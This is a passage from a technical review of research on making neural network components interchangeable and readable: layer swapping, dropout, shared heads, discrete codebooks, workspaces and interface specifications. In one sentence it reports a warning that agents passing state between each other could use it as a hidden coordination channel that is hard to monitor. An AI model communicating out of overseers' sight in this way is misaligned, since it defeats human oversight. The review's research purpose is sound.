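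qbolec suggested training several transformers in parallel from different random starting weights, and now and then exchanging the nth layer of one for the nth layer of another. The worry behind this was that strong optimisation produces tangled solutions, in which a layer exploits accidental details of how its neighbours work. If a different layer might replace a neighbour at any moment, those details stop being dependable. qbolec hoped that the layers would then settle on a definite format at each boundary, and that this might be easier for people to interpret. The post also mentions other ways of cutting networks up, such as joining the first n layers of one network to the remaining layers of another, or deleting layers. Researchers have tried close relatives of these two, for reasons that had little to do with interpretability.

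### What exchanging layers would reward

Take K networks of L layers each. If each layer can come from any of the networks, there are K^L possible assemblies. Four networks of 12 layers give 4¹², or about 16.8 million. Ordinary training tunes only four of these, the ones whose layers all come from the same network. The proposal implies minimising the average loss over all of them:

average of ℓ( f_L[k_L] ∘ … ∘ f₂[k₂] ∘ f₁[k₁] (x), y ), over all examples (x, y) and all choices of k₁, …, k_L from 1 to K

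Here f₂[3] is layer 2 of network 3, ∘ means that each layer receives the output of the layer to its right, and ℓ is the loss on one example. A program can run gradient descent on one random assembly for each batch of examples, so it doesn't need to go through every assembly.

The two-weight network from the first section shows what this changes. With weights of 2 and 3, or of 6 and 1, the network turns an input of 5 into 30. If we exchange the second weights, the first network multiplies 5 by 2 and then by 1 to give 10, while the second multiplies 5 by 6 and then by 3 to give 90. Both original networks have zero loss under ordinary training, but the average loss over all four assemblies is zero only if the networks have the same first weight and the same second weight. A mismatch between their codes now raises the loss, so gradient descent tends to reduce it.

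A first attempt to swap parts between real networks should fail for the same reason. In *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations*, Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari (2021) point out that independently trained image networks generally respond to different patterns and scale their activations differently. Even where two networks have an equivalent feature, its position in each network's list of activations is arbitrary.

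The objective rewards only agreement between the networks. If we recode the messages at one boundary with the same matrix R in all K networks, every assembly computes what it did before, so an unreadable common format scores as well as a readable one. The networks could also satisfy the objective by becoming copies of each other. Each layer could then rely on its neighbour's accidental details again, because every replacement would share them. Different starting weights make this less likely at first, but the objective pushes the networks to become more alike.

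If thousands of training steps pass between swaps, each layer can readapt to its new neighbours every time, and the networks may never have to develop a shared format. Frequent swaps come closer to the objective above.

### Layers that work with any neighbour

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024, *LayerShuffle*) wanted image models that could run across many loosely connected devices, where a part might fail or receive its input out of order. They took a trained vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, and continued training it with its 12 layers in a new random order for every batch. They then built 100 mixed networks, taking each of the 12 layers from a different model. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

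| Layers used | Ordinary training | Shuffled training |
|---|---|---|
| One model, original order | 82.61% | 75.22% |
| One model, random order | 0.13% | 62.77% |
| Each layer from a different model | 1.87% (original order) | 59.68% (random order) |

No two layers in a mixed network had trained together, yet mixing lowered the shuffled models' scores by only about three points. The experiment differs from qbolec's proposal in that the models never exchanged layers during training. All the models came from one base model and trained on the same data, and Freiberger and colleagues claim the result only under those conditions. The shared origin can't fully explain the result, though, because the ordinary models had it too and still collapsed when mixed. Their collapse is surprising because they had trained for only one further pass through the data, while the shuffled models had up to 20 passes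 in which to drift apart.

The layers may not have settled on a single format. Freiberger and colleagues plotted one layer's outputs and found that they occupied different regions depending on the layer's position in the network. In a variant that rewarded each layer for making its position predictable, a simple probe identified the position from the layer's output 99.99% of the time. A layer may therefore have learned several codes and use whichever suits its position. Someone who had worked out its code near the start of the network might then have to work out another near the end.

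*Random Recursive Models* (Mohamud and Ravanelli, 2026) goes further and removes fixed layer positions. Its model applies a layer chosen at random from a small pool at each step, so two layers and 16 steps allow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, sequences. Any layer may have to read its own output or another's, and the same final layer always reads the result. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a two-layer pool reached 91.4% accuracy in eight steps, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary eight-layer transformer with about four times as many weights. A four-layer pool slightly outperformed an eight-layer transformer at Sudoku.

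Layers can therefore be interchangeable without losing much accuracy, at least in small models. Freiberger and colleagues saw a larger drop in accuracy, perhaps because they started from a model that had already learned a fixed order. Neither group tested whether people could read the messages between layers. Mohamud and Ravanelli warn that if larger agents replaced the layers, they could use the state they pass along as a hidden channel for coordination, which would be hard to monitor.

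Training can also skip layers at random. *Swapout* (2016) suggests that the other layers then learn to compensate for the missing one. *Stimulative Training of Residual Networks* (2022) describes a training method after which an image network lost no more than 3% accuracy, whichever layers were deleted. But a layer that can do without a neighbour can't necessarily work with a new one. Freiberger and colleagues also trained a model with randomly deleted layers, and it still failed when they ran its layers in random order. If several layers can do the same job, a reader may also have to find and decode that job in several places.

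### Whether dropout makes networks harder to read

A commenter on qbolec's post pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton had a similar analogy to sexual reproduction in mind when he invented dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so no neuron can depend on any other being present. Another commenter thought that dropout makes networks less interpretable, at least by simple methods, but was going from memory and couldn't name the experiments that had shown this.

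There is a good theoretical reason to expect it. If a single neuron carries the concept of a dog and dropout silences a fifth of all neurons, the concept disappears one time in five. Spreading it over many neurons protects it. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, worked out how much a network gains from this. If C is the information a layer could carry without noise, D the share of neurons silenced and N the number of layers with dropout, then

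- a code without redundancy delivers about C(1 − D)^N
- a code with enough redundancy to correct errors delivers about C(1 − D)

When dropout silences a fifth of the neurons in each of five layers, the first code keeps about 33% of its capacity and the second about 80%. Dropout therefore discourages neurons that each stand for one concept. Marshall and Kirchner leave open whether dropout makes a layer as a whole easier or harder to read. In their experiments, random combinations of neurons captured more of the input when dropout was higher, which suggests that dropout might help a reader who looks at many neurons at once.

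Experiments with dropout in image networks give mixed results. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that dropout in one layer greatly reduced the number of neurons with a recognisable meaning. *Network Dissection* (2017), which matched neurons against a large set of labelled visual concepts, found that a network trained without dropout had more neurons that detected textures but fewer that detected objects. The second experiment removed dropout only from the final layers and examined an earlier one, so the two results don't directly conflict.

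Dropout may also leave fewer features to decode. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to judge whether certain groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features of which only a few are active at a time, and counted the features, giving little weight to those that were rarely or weakly active. Dropout reduced this count by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues think redundant copies of important features crowd out less important ones. Accuracy also fell, so part of the reduction came from the networks learning less.

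The commenter was probably right about reading neurons one at a time, but the argument doesn't carry over neatly to swapping layers. Dropout removes part of a layer's output, and a network can guard against that loss by copying each concept across more neurons. A swap replaces the whole layer with another working one, whose output is complete but may encode concepts differently. Extra copies wouldn't help the next layer use an encoding it wasn't trained on.

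### Two networks and a shared reader

Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari, at Google Research, came closest to testing whether separate networks can learn to use each other's parts. They wanted a library of components that engineers could combine without further training. They cut ResNet-56, an image network with three stages of nine blocks each, after the second stage. The part before the cut is the feature extractor, and the part after it is the head, which turns features into a category.

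One network learned to classify CIFAR-10 and the other STL-10, a similar set of photographs. Each set has ten categories, nine of which they share. The researchers then attached the extractor from one network to the head from the other and measured accuracy immediately. They tested each combination on the nine shared categories, using photographs from the set its extractor had trained on. The recombination accuracy is the average of the two results.

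They tried three ways of encouraging the parts to fit:

- **A shared rotation head.** The program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and an additional head has to work out the angle from the extractor's features. Both networks use the same additional head.
- **A shared head for common classes.** An additional head, again the same one for both networks, has to tell the nine common categories apart. Images from the tenth category don't count towards its loss.
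- **Identical starting weights.** Both networks start as exact copies and then train separately.

With either shared head, each network minimises its own classification loss plus the shared head's loss. The extractors have to produce compatible features because the same head takes input from both, just as B received input from both A and C in the first section. Each network keeps a separate head for its own task, and the researchers never recombined parts during training. They relied on the compatibility carrying over from the shared head to the separate ones.

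| Training | Recombination accuracy |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.6% |
| Identical starting weights | 25.1% |
| Shared rotation head | 50.1% |
| Shared head for common classes | 65.8% |
| All three | 76.7% |
| Upper bound: each network keeps its own head | 85.6% |

Independent networks did no better than guessing. The rotation head raised accuracy to 50.1% without using any category labels, presumably because the features that show a dog's orientation also help to identify it. Gygli and colleagues expect the method to work less well when the shared task and the main task depend on different features.

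The networks did no worse on their original tasks. With all three methods, each network averaged 86.3% with its own head. This supports the argument that a great many codes work equally well, since making the networks agree on one did not make them perform worse.

Part of the gap between 76.7% and 85.6% comes from the mismatch between the two sets of photographs. When both networks trained on CIFAR-10, any two of the methods together came within 1.1 points of the upper bound. The shared head for common classes also needs a fair number of them. Combined with identical starting weights, it did almost as well with eight common classes as with nine, but with six or fewer its accuracy was at most 59.4%, below the 61.8% for the rotation head. Fewer classes also meant fewer training images, so it isn't clear which of the two mattered.

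The parts fit together less directly than the table suggests. ResNet-56 uses batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each feature to a standard average and spread. A trained network normally uses averages and spreads stored during training, but Gygli and colleagues recalculated them from the test images. Much of the success depended on this step. With the stored values, the combination of identical starting weights and the common-class head reached only 32.4%. Recalculating the values needs no labels and can't reorder or mix features, but it is in effect a very simple adapter.

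### Codes that have already settled

Engineers often start from a network already trained on something else, so Gygli and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks pretrained on rotated ImageNet photographs. When both networks started from the same pretrained weights, recombination accuracy was 74.3% without any other method for making them compatible. Adding the common-class head raised it to 82.7%.

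The shared heads worked much worse when the two networks started from separately pretrained weights than when they started from random weights. Accuracy fell from 50.1% to 19.7% with the rotation head and from 65.8% to 52.3% with the common-class head. It seems that once two networks have settled on different codes, a shared head has trouble moving them to a common one. Similarly, in Marincat's experiments, a society learned a new task faster after losing its old communication parts than with them. A designer who wants a common format should therefore train for it from the start.

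The networks don't have to train at the same time, though. The researchers also trained one network with both shared heads, froze those heads, and then trained the other network, from the same starting weights, to work with them. Recombination accuracy was 72.7%, only four points lower than with joint training. The frozen heads work much like an interface specified before training, except that the first network's training determines what they can read.

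Networks can also be compatible without having very similar features. Gygli and colleagues measured the correlation between the two extractors' corresponding features on the same images. It was 0.38 with the rotation head and 0.19 with the common-class head, but the common-class head gave better recombination. With identical pretrained weights, adding the common-class head left the correlation unchanged and raised recombination accuracy by more than eight points. This is probably because a head uses only some of its input, so features can differ greatly without affecting its output. Swapping components is therefore a better test of compatibility than measuring feature similarity.

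### One head for three designs

Both networks so far had the same layout, so they may have matched because they had come to work alike. An experiment by Gygli and colleagues addresses this more directly. They trained extractors of three designs (ResNet-56, a wider ResNet, and MobileNet V2, a network for phones) together with one shared head on five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. They then froze the wide ResNet's extractor and used its features to train the head on all ten.

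The updated head also worked with the other two extractors, which had never trained on the five new categories. It reached 91.7% accuracy with ResNet-56 and 91.6% with MobileNet V2. A head trained on only the original five categories could have scored at most 50%. Complete networks trained on all ten categories reached 94.6% and 93.3%, respectively.

This is close to what Ruthenis wanted, but with a trained head in place of a person. The head learned what some new messages meant from one extractor and could then read them from two others. The result is also good evidence that components can share a message format without sharing an internal structure, since the three extractors differ in width and types of layers. However, each extractor ended in a small additional layer that was trained with it and may have translated its output into the common format. Gygli and colleagues didn't compare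 the extractors' inner workings, so the experiment can't show whether a shared reader makes components more alike inside.

They also tested only one boundary at a time. When they moved the cut in the original experiment, recombination accuracy declined slightly up to the first block of the third stage and considerably after that. They suspect that late features are too specific to each network and its task. qbolec's proposal requires agreement at every boundary, including these late ones.

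Also, no one checked whether people could read the features at the cut, and successful recombination doesn't show that they could. *Network Dissection* applied a random rotation to the 256 features in one layer of a trained network. The next layer can undo this rotation, leaving the network's answers unchanged, but the number of distinct concepts that the researchers could match to single features fell by 80%. Applying the same rotation to two compatible extractors would make their features much harder to read, but wouldn't affect recombination if both heads undid it.

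## Modules that must use one discrete code

Gygli and colleagues made separate networks compatible by giving them a common reader. A designer can also restrict the messages, so that components can only communicate using vectors from one short list. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), Liu, Lamb and colleagues tried this in networks made of several modules. They compare it to language, where two people may think of cats quite differently but still use the same word.

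A codebook is a list of vectors, each of which is called a code. The designer sets the number of codes, and training determines what they mean.

### Replacing a message with the nearest codes

The program cuts each message into G segments of equal length and replaces each segment with the nearest of L codes. Suppose the message is (0.9, 0.1, −0.2, 1.1), G is 2, and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first segment becomes (1, 0) and the second (0, 1), so the receiver gets (1, 0, 0, 1). A slightly different message, such as (0.8, 0.1, −0.1, 1.0), would also arrive as (1, 0, 0, 1).

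Replacing each segment with its nearest code is awkward for gradient descent, because a tiny change to a segment almost never changes which code is nearest, so the gradient is zero. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the code and applies it to the original segment as though no replacement had happened. For example, if the sender's first number is 0.9, the code replaces it with 1, and a number above 1 would lower the loss, then the sender learns to raise its 0.9.

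Two more terms in the loss keep codes and messages close to each other:

loss = task loss + (1/G) × sum over segments of ( ‖sg(s) − e‖² + 0.25 ‖s − sg(e)‖² )

Here, s is a segment, e is its nearest code, and sg holds a quantity fixed. The first term moves the code (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.1). The second moves the sender's output towards the code, a quarter as strongly. The task loss trains the senders and receivers but doesn't move the codes directly.

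If each of a message's 4 segments is one of the 16 vectors in the codebook, there are 16⁴ = 65,536 possible messages. A fifth segment would raise this to about a million with the same codebook.

### What a shared codebook leaves open

A codebook removes much of the freedom described in the first section. If one pair of components switched to the sum-and-difference code, its messages would no longer match the codes the other pairs use. But each pair can still assign its own meanings to the codes. There are 16! (about 21 trillion) ways to assign 16 meanings to 16 codes, and all of them give the same loss if the senders and receivers are flexible enough. Code 7 could mean "red" between one pair and "left" between another. It could also mean something different in each segment, as the digit 7 does in 70 and 7,000.

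As before, shared weights push each code towards a single meaning. In two of the three architectures that Liu and colleagues tested, the same weights read the messages at every object or position, so a code should mean much the same throughout a layer. In the third, each module has its own weights, and the codebook alone does little to make a code mean the same thing across modules.

The program combines everything arriving at a module before replacing the total with codes, which is later than the comparison with language suggests. One code can therefore stand for a blend of several senders' outputs. When Liu and colleagues instead replaced the separate messages between objects with codes before adding them up, results were significantly worse and varied a lot between runs.

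### Results on unfamiliar inputs

The first architecture was a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each object in a scene and passes messages between every pair. Liu and colleagues trained it to predict how objects would move. In the grid worlds, they trained it with five objects and tested it with two or three. In the other task, they trained it on three colliding balls and tested it with balls of another size. The codebook significantly improved predictions in the grid worlds and also improved them for the balls.

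Another experiment used frames from eight Atari games, with testing starting at a different point in the game from training. The score is the share of cases in which the predicted state was closer to the true one than to any other. It rose in all eight games, from 0.14 to 0.30 in Pong but only from 0.87 to 0.88 in Double Dunk. Five of the improvements are statistically significant at the 5% level, though the paper counts six.

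The architecture with separate weights for each module was a recurrent network of six modules, four of them active at a time. The network learned to add numbers followed by 500 meaningless tokens, and the codebook helped when 1,000 tokens followed instead. The codebook also helped moderately with handwritten digits at resolutions the network hadn't seen.

Transformers were tested on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about coloured shapes in a picture. The test pictures were of the same kind as the training pictures, so this measures ordinary accuracy.

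| Transformer | One object | Two objects | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | 97.8% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| 1 segment | 98.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| 8 segments | 98.8% | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| 16 segments | 98.0% | 84.0% | 61.3% |

The gains are largest where the answer depends on combining information about several objects, which fits the idea that the codebook improves communication. However, the codebook covered only the attention output in the last two layers. Its codes were added to a residual stream that was still continuous, so most of what passed through these transformers was never in the code.

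Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. An unfamiliar input may lead a sender to produce a vector that never occurred in training, but the receiver still gets familiar codes. To formalise the advantage of having few messages, they consider any function of a message, such as the loss that the rest of the network goes on to compute. For each possible message, they compare its contribution to the average over n examples with its contribution to the true average. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

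- α √( (G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) with a codebook
- α √( (m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ) plus a term for noise, without one

where α is the largest value the function can take and m is how many numbers the message contains. With 16 codes, 4 segments, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the first limit is 0.027α. For a continuous message of 64 numbers, the second is 0.161α before the noise term.

The theorems give weaker support than they appear to. They assume that the examples and future messages come from the same distribution, so they can't explain the results on unfamiliar inputs. They also treat one message at a time. A further theorem in the appendix covers the whole loss, but its limit grows with the number of possible messages, 65,536, instead of the logarithm of that number. This limit only becomes informative with hundreds of thousands of examples, although the continuous version is even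 worse.

Liu and colleagues expected that a shared code would make it easier to swap one component for another, but they didn't try it.

### A small workspace that every module reads

Several of the same researchers had already tried limiting how much modules can send at once. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021), specialist modules communicate through a workspace with a few slots rather than in pairs. They compete to write to it, and then all of them read it. A similar workspace arose in Claude without anyone designing it.

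Let R be a table with one row for each specialist's current state, and M a table with one row for each slot. Each round has three steps:

1. **Write.** M ← softmax( (M W_q)(R W_k)ᵀ / √d ) R W_v. Each slot scores every specialist, and the softmax turns the scores into shares of what goes into the slot. In a stricter version, only the few specialists with the highest scores can write. A gate controls how much of the old contents to keep.
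2. **Broadcast.** hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ. Specialist i scores the slots in the same way and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to its state hᵢ.
3. **Update.** Each specialist processes its new state, for example with an ordinary transformer layer.

Writing to and reading from a few slots takes fewer comparisons than pairwise attention when there are many specialists. With 100 specialists and eight slots, it takes 1,600 comparisons instead of 10,000.

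Goyal and colleagues argue that a shared channel requires a common language. A warning must have the same effect whether it comes from a module for sound or one for vision, though each module can use its own internal representation. Ruthenis expected shards to be arranged this way. The equations put some pressure on specialists to share a code, since the same matrix W_v translates every specialist's state, and a specialist that recoded its state alone would change what it writes. But two specialists could still put the same warning in different parts of a slot if the readers learned to check both. Goyal and colleagues didn't compare the specialists' codes.

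The results are mostly about performance. Transformers with a workspace learned to recognise equilateral triangles faster and more accurately than ordinary transformers, and they also learned Sort-of-CLEVR faster. The workspace made almost no difference in tracking a hidden object through a video (71.3% against 70.8%). With recurrent modules trained on one Atari game and then another, the median score was 1.13 times that of pairwise communication on the first game and 1.11 times on the second.

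The most informative experiment varied the number of slots. The network had to predict the paths of bouncing balls, and a score measured how cleanly it assigned different balls to different modules, with 1 being perfect.

| Communication | Separation of the balls |
|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.28 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 |

A workspace can evidently be too small or too large, so designers would have to find the right size by trial. A workspace of the right size makes it easier to tell what each module is for, though it doesn't reveal what the vectors in the workspace mean. In another test, four modules drew rows of handwritten digits. With pairwise communication, a single module was active for every pixel. With a workspace, one module drew the digits and two others drew different parts of the background.

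More recent designs use the workspace in language models. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) describes a design whose four modules can communicate only through a workspace. Switching off the workspace provably limits the information they can exchange, so researchers can test whether the modules use what they receive. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), another group has built a workspace into pretrained language models.

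### Whether people can read the codes

Liu and colleagues didn't examine what their codes meant. In principle, a codebook is a good starting point for a reader, who can list every code and collect the inputs that produced it. The size of a dictionary of code meanings depends on how consistently the network uses the codes. With 16 codes and 4 segments, the dictionary needs 16 entries if each code always means the same thing, 64 if the meaning depends on the segment, and 384 if it also depends on which of six modules is involved. If the four segments make sense only in combination, it could need an entry for each of the 65,536 possible combinations.

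In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) made an early attempt to read discrete codes in language models. They inserted codebooks after the attention heads or MLP blocks of trained transformers and continued training. Each codebook replaces an activation with the sum of the k codes that have the highest cosine similarity to it, where k is usually less than 1% of the codebook's size. Each head or block has its own codebook, so the experiments test whether discrete codes are readable but not whether components can share them.

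The first test used strings of digits from an artificial system with 100 states, where each state could lead to ten others. Tamkin and colleagues found codes that stood for single states, although the MLP layers had only 128 neurons each. When such a code was active, the system was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another made the model predict what would follow the second state.

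These codes came from a model with k = 1, which made valid moves between states 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the original model. Raising k to 128 closed almost all of this gap, but the reader would then have to interpret 128 codes at once. Each state also had codes in three layers, and changing them in one layer had much less effect than changing them in all three.

The largest model had 410 million weights and trained on Wikipedia articles. With eight codes active per attention head, it predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million weights. Without codebooks, it predicted 50.5% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active throughout texts on a particular topic, then forced those codes to be active while the model generated text.

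| Topic | Codes found | Heads containing them | Texts on the topic, before | Texts on the topic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 4 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Football | 18 | 8 | 7.5% | 95% |
| Films | 12 | 5 | 27.5% | 90% |
| Songs | 17 | 11 | 20% | 85% |

The codes clearly affect what the model writes about. But the table also shows that, because the codebooks are separate, a reader has to find football 18 times in eight places. Some codes are also harder to recognise than these. One that seemed to be about fighting was active on "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

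### Discrete codes in larger models

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 1.3 billion weights. Much of the overhead of large codebooks comes from storing them and loading them from memory, so the models compute each vector from its index number with a fixed formula. Training them still takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training ordinary models of similar ability, though far less than training weight-sparse models.

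Each MLP block can read only the selected vectors. On three well-studied tasks, changing the model's answer took fewer edits than with sparse autoencoders fitted to an ordinary model. The features were somewhat harder to describe, scoring 0.80 on an automated test against 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder. Each selected vector also has a strength, which can be negative, so the code isn't purely discrete. A vector's meaning at positive strength was usually unrelated to its meaning at negative strength. Fixing the vectors in advance evidently doesn't fix their meanings, and nothing makes a vector mean the same thing in two layers.

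Codes can also carry a model's reasoning from one step to the next. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned written solutions to mathematics problems into images, compressed them into sequences of learned codes, and added the codes to the vocabularies of models with up to 8 billion weights. The models then reasoned in codes, using up to 20 times fewer tokens, and did better than earlier models that reasoned in continuous vectors. A separate decoder translates the codes back into text. The last stage of training rewards the model if another model can reach the right answer from the translation. This directly encourages readable messages, which most of the other methods don't do. But the decoder translates whole sequences, so it can succeed even if no single code has a stable meaning.

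Other large models are made readable in different ways. The 8-billion-weight model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts that were labeled before training. Researchers can also fit a codebook to a finished model. People using the concepts from one such method, described in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), could work out the model's prediction 78% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary clustering. Fitting a codebook afterward helps people read the model but does not train its components to share a code.

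None of these larger models makes all its components use one learned codebook, so it remains unclear whether Liu and colleagues' approach would work at this scale, or whether a person who had learned the codes from one component could read another. Some research on connecting whole language models is also moving away from discrete messages. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *StateBridge* that converting a model's activations into tokens discards useful information, so they rotate the activations and pass them directly to the next model. Liu and colleagues accept that discrete messages can limit what a network is able to compute, and suggest combining them with continuous ones. That would probably improve performance, but training could then move whatever doesn't fit the codes into the continuous channel, where someone reading the codes would miss it.

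## Networks trained to a published interface specification

A codebook limits which vectors components can send, but training determines what each vector means. A designer can instead write down the meanings first and train every network to use them. Alireza Bagheri, an independent researcher, tried this in the single-author paper *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026), using small networks that exchange packets without adapters. The idea builds on earlier work in image search.

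### Fixed targets in image search

An image search service stores a vector for every picture in its collection and compares each new picture's vector with the stored ones. A new version of the network usually encodes pictures differently from the old one, so after an update the engineers have to reprocess the whole collection.

*CoReS* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2021) fixes the network's last layer before training. This layer has one direction for each category, and training pushes the network's vector for each picture towards the direction of that picture's category. Ordinary networks learn these directions, but in CoReS they point to the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, and stay the same in every version of the network. With three categories, the directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The designers also leave some corners spare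 for categories they may add later.

In the two-weight network from the first section, any w and v whose product was 6 solved the task. If the designer fixes v at 2 in every network, each one has to learn w = 3, so all their messages follow the same code.

Biondi and colleagues count two versions of a network as compatible if comparing the new version's vectors with the old version's works better than using the old version alone. In a face-recognition test with nine updates, 58% of version pairs were compatible, compared with 9% for an earlier method that trains each new version to work with its predecessor's last layer.

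Under the formal definition of compatibility, replacing one of two old vectors with a new one must not move pictures of the same category further apart or pictures of different categories closer together. Biondi, Pernici and colleagues could prove only the first of these conditions in *Stationary Representations* (2024). In *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (2026), they proved that both hold on average for vectors compared by angle, provided that each category's vectors cluster more tightly after every update.

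Fixed targets don't guarantee compatibility in practice. In one experiment, researchers trained a network in seven rounds and twice replaced it with a better one. Six methods without fixed targets produced no compatible pairs. With two methods that used fixed targets but differed in how they tied each version to its predecessor, 5% and 95% of pairs were compatible.

### What the specification contains

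Bagheri's specification is a contract that the designer publishes before anyone trains a network to meet it. It states:

1. where in the computation the exchange takes place
2. what form a packet has, for example a list of four numbers
3. what packets mean, and which packets are valid for each meaning
4. what a recipient must be able to compute from any valid packet, together with any input that arrives later

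The first item has to describe a role, not a layer number. The end of the second block holds the finished result in a network with two blocks of layers, but it is only halfway through a network with four. When Bagheri kept the exchange at the second block of four-block networks, reinserting a network's own packet restored only 68.5% of its performance on average, and 19% in the worst case. Moving the exchange to the final block solved the problem.

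A packet takes this path:

private state → public packet → private state

An exporter turns the sender's internal activations into a packet, and an importer turns the packet into activations that the recipient can use. The specification fixes the exporter. Each network learns an importer during training, using only its own packets, and doesn't adjust the importer for any other sender.

The contract doesn't prescribe a training method. In most of the experiments, Bagheri used the loss

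L = L_task + λ L_anchor

where L_task measures errors in the final answer, L_anchor measures how far the packet is from its published meaning, and λ sets the weight of the second term (usually 1). Bagheri calls the second term semantic anchoring.

Suppose a packet has four numbers and represents one of four values. The anchor loss treats the numbers as scores, turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability for the right value. If the right value is the first of the four, the packet (3, 0, 0, 0) gives it a probability of 87%, so the loss is 0.14. The packet (0, 3, 0, 0) gives it a probability of 4%, so the loss is 3.14. Without the anchor loss, the network could use either packet to represent the first value, because the importer could learn to read it.

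In principle, such a contract makes it unnecessary to test every pair of networks, because any sender that produces only valid packets will work with any recipient that handles every valid packet correctly. A hundred senders and a hundred recipients would need 200 checks instead of 10,000. But there are usually infinitely many valid packets, so no experiment can fully check even one recipient. Bagheri mostly tested packets that trained networks actually produced.

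### The same skill with different codes

To see how much the supervised meanings matter, Bagheri trained eight small networks on a retrieval task. Each problem pairs two keys with values and asks for the value of one key. Four networks were trained with the anchor loss and four without it. Both groups had the same design, training problems and random starting weights. All eight networks answered every problem correctly.

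Bagheri then transplanted packets between different networks, using new problems. Guessing would give 25%.

| Sender | Recipient | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised meanings | Supervised meanings | 100% |
| No supervised meanings | No supervised meanings | 35.65% |
| No supervised meanings | Supervised meanings | 21.06% |
| Supervised meanings | No supervised meanings | 15.39% |

The last row shows that a packet with a published meaning is no use to a recipient that has learned a private code.

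This is a fairly easy case, because the packet's published meaning is the answer itself. The supervised networks were trained to use a specified number for each answer, while each of the other networks learned its own arrangement. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because each group had only four networks, and the 95% interval runs from 28 to 100 percentage points.

A larger experiment on a similar task tested what makes the exchange work. Bagheri gave the recipient an altered problem, inserted another network's packet for the original problem, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

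recovery = (p_transplant − p_altered) / (p_original − p_altered)

Each p is the probability that the recipient assigns to the original answer. If p is 0.95 on the original problem, 0.05 on the altered one and 0.90 after the transplant, recovery is 0.85/0.90, or about 0.94. The advantage is this recovery minus the recovery from a packet for the altered problem, which should restore nothing.

| How the networks were connected | Advantage |
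|---|---|
| Supervised meanings | 0.968 |
| Supervised meanings, different coordinates | 0.993 |
| Same packet size and exporter, no supervised meanings | −0.006 |
| Nonlinear adapter fitted to each pair after training | 0.966 |
| One shared space fitted to existing networks | 0.952 |

The third row shows that squeezing information through four numbers is not enough to make networks use the same code. In the second row, Bagheri changed the exporter to mix the numbers in the same way for every network. This did no harm, because agreement depends only on all the networks using the same coordinates. It need not make the packets harder for people to read either, since the specification includes the decoder.

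The last two rows show that translation after training can work about as well. Marincat's adapters failed, but they had to handle values missing from their training examples. However, fitting an adapter or a shared space requires activations from the existing networks. A developer who has the specification can train a compatible network without them.

### Sending half of a calculation

A packet that contains the answer leaves the recipient little to do. Bagheri therefore designed a task in which the answer doesn't exist yet when the sender produces its packet. The sender receives two numbers from 0 to 3, s and r₁, and adds them, wrapping around at 4:

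m = (s + r₁) mod 4

The recipient gets the packet and a third number, r₂, which the sender never receives. It has to compute

y = (m + r₂) mod 4

If s is 3 and r₁ is 2, then m is 1. The final answer is 1, 2, 3 or 0 when r₂ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively. These four values of r₂ are equally likely, so a sender that put a finished answer in the packet would be right only 25% of the time. To do better, the recipient has to combine the packet with r₂.

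Across 2,450 ordered pairs of networks, recovery was 0.838, compared with 0.049 for packets from altered problems. Recipients were therefore calculating with numbers received from other networks. The calculation is very simple, and each recipient had already learned to do it with its own packets.

Bagheri obtained similar results in another task with more information in each packet. The sender stores four facts, each a key with a list of four numbers, before the question arrives. Bagheri trained thirty networks first and thirty more later, all to the same specification. Packets from other networks gave a mean squared error of 0.0085, against 0.2995 when Bagheri changed the queried fact. Exchange between the earlier and later networks worked equally well in both directions.

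### Three specified factors and one omitted

In all these tasks, the specification covered everything the recipient needed. Bagheri's most informative experiment left part of it out.

Each problem is like a card with a colour, a shape, a size and a pattern. These four factors are independent and have four possible values each, which makes 256 combinations. The sender processes the card and produces a packet. The recipient then receives a question about one of the factors and has to give its value. Because the sender produces the packet before the question is revealed, the packet has to carry all four values.

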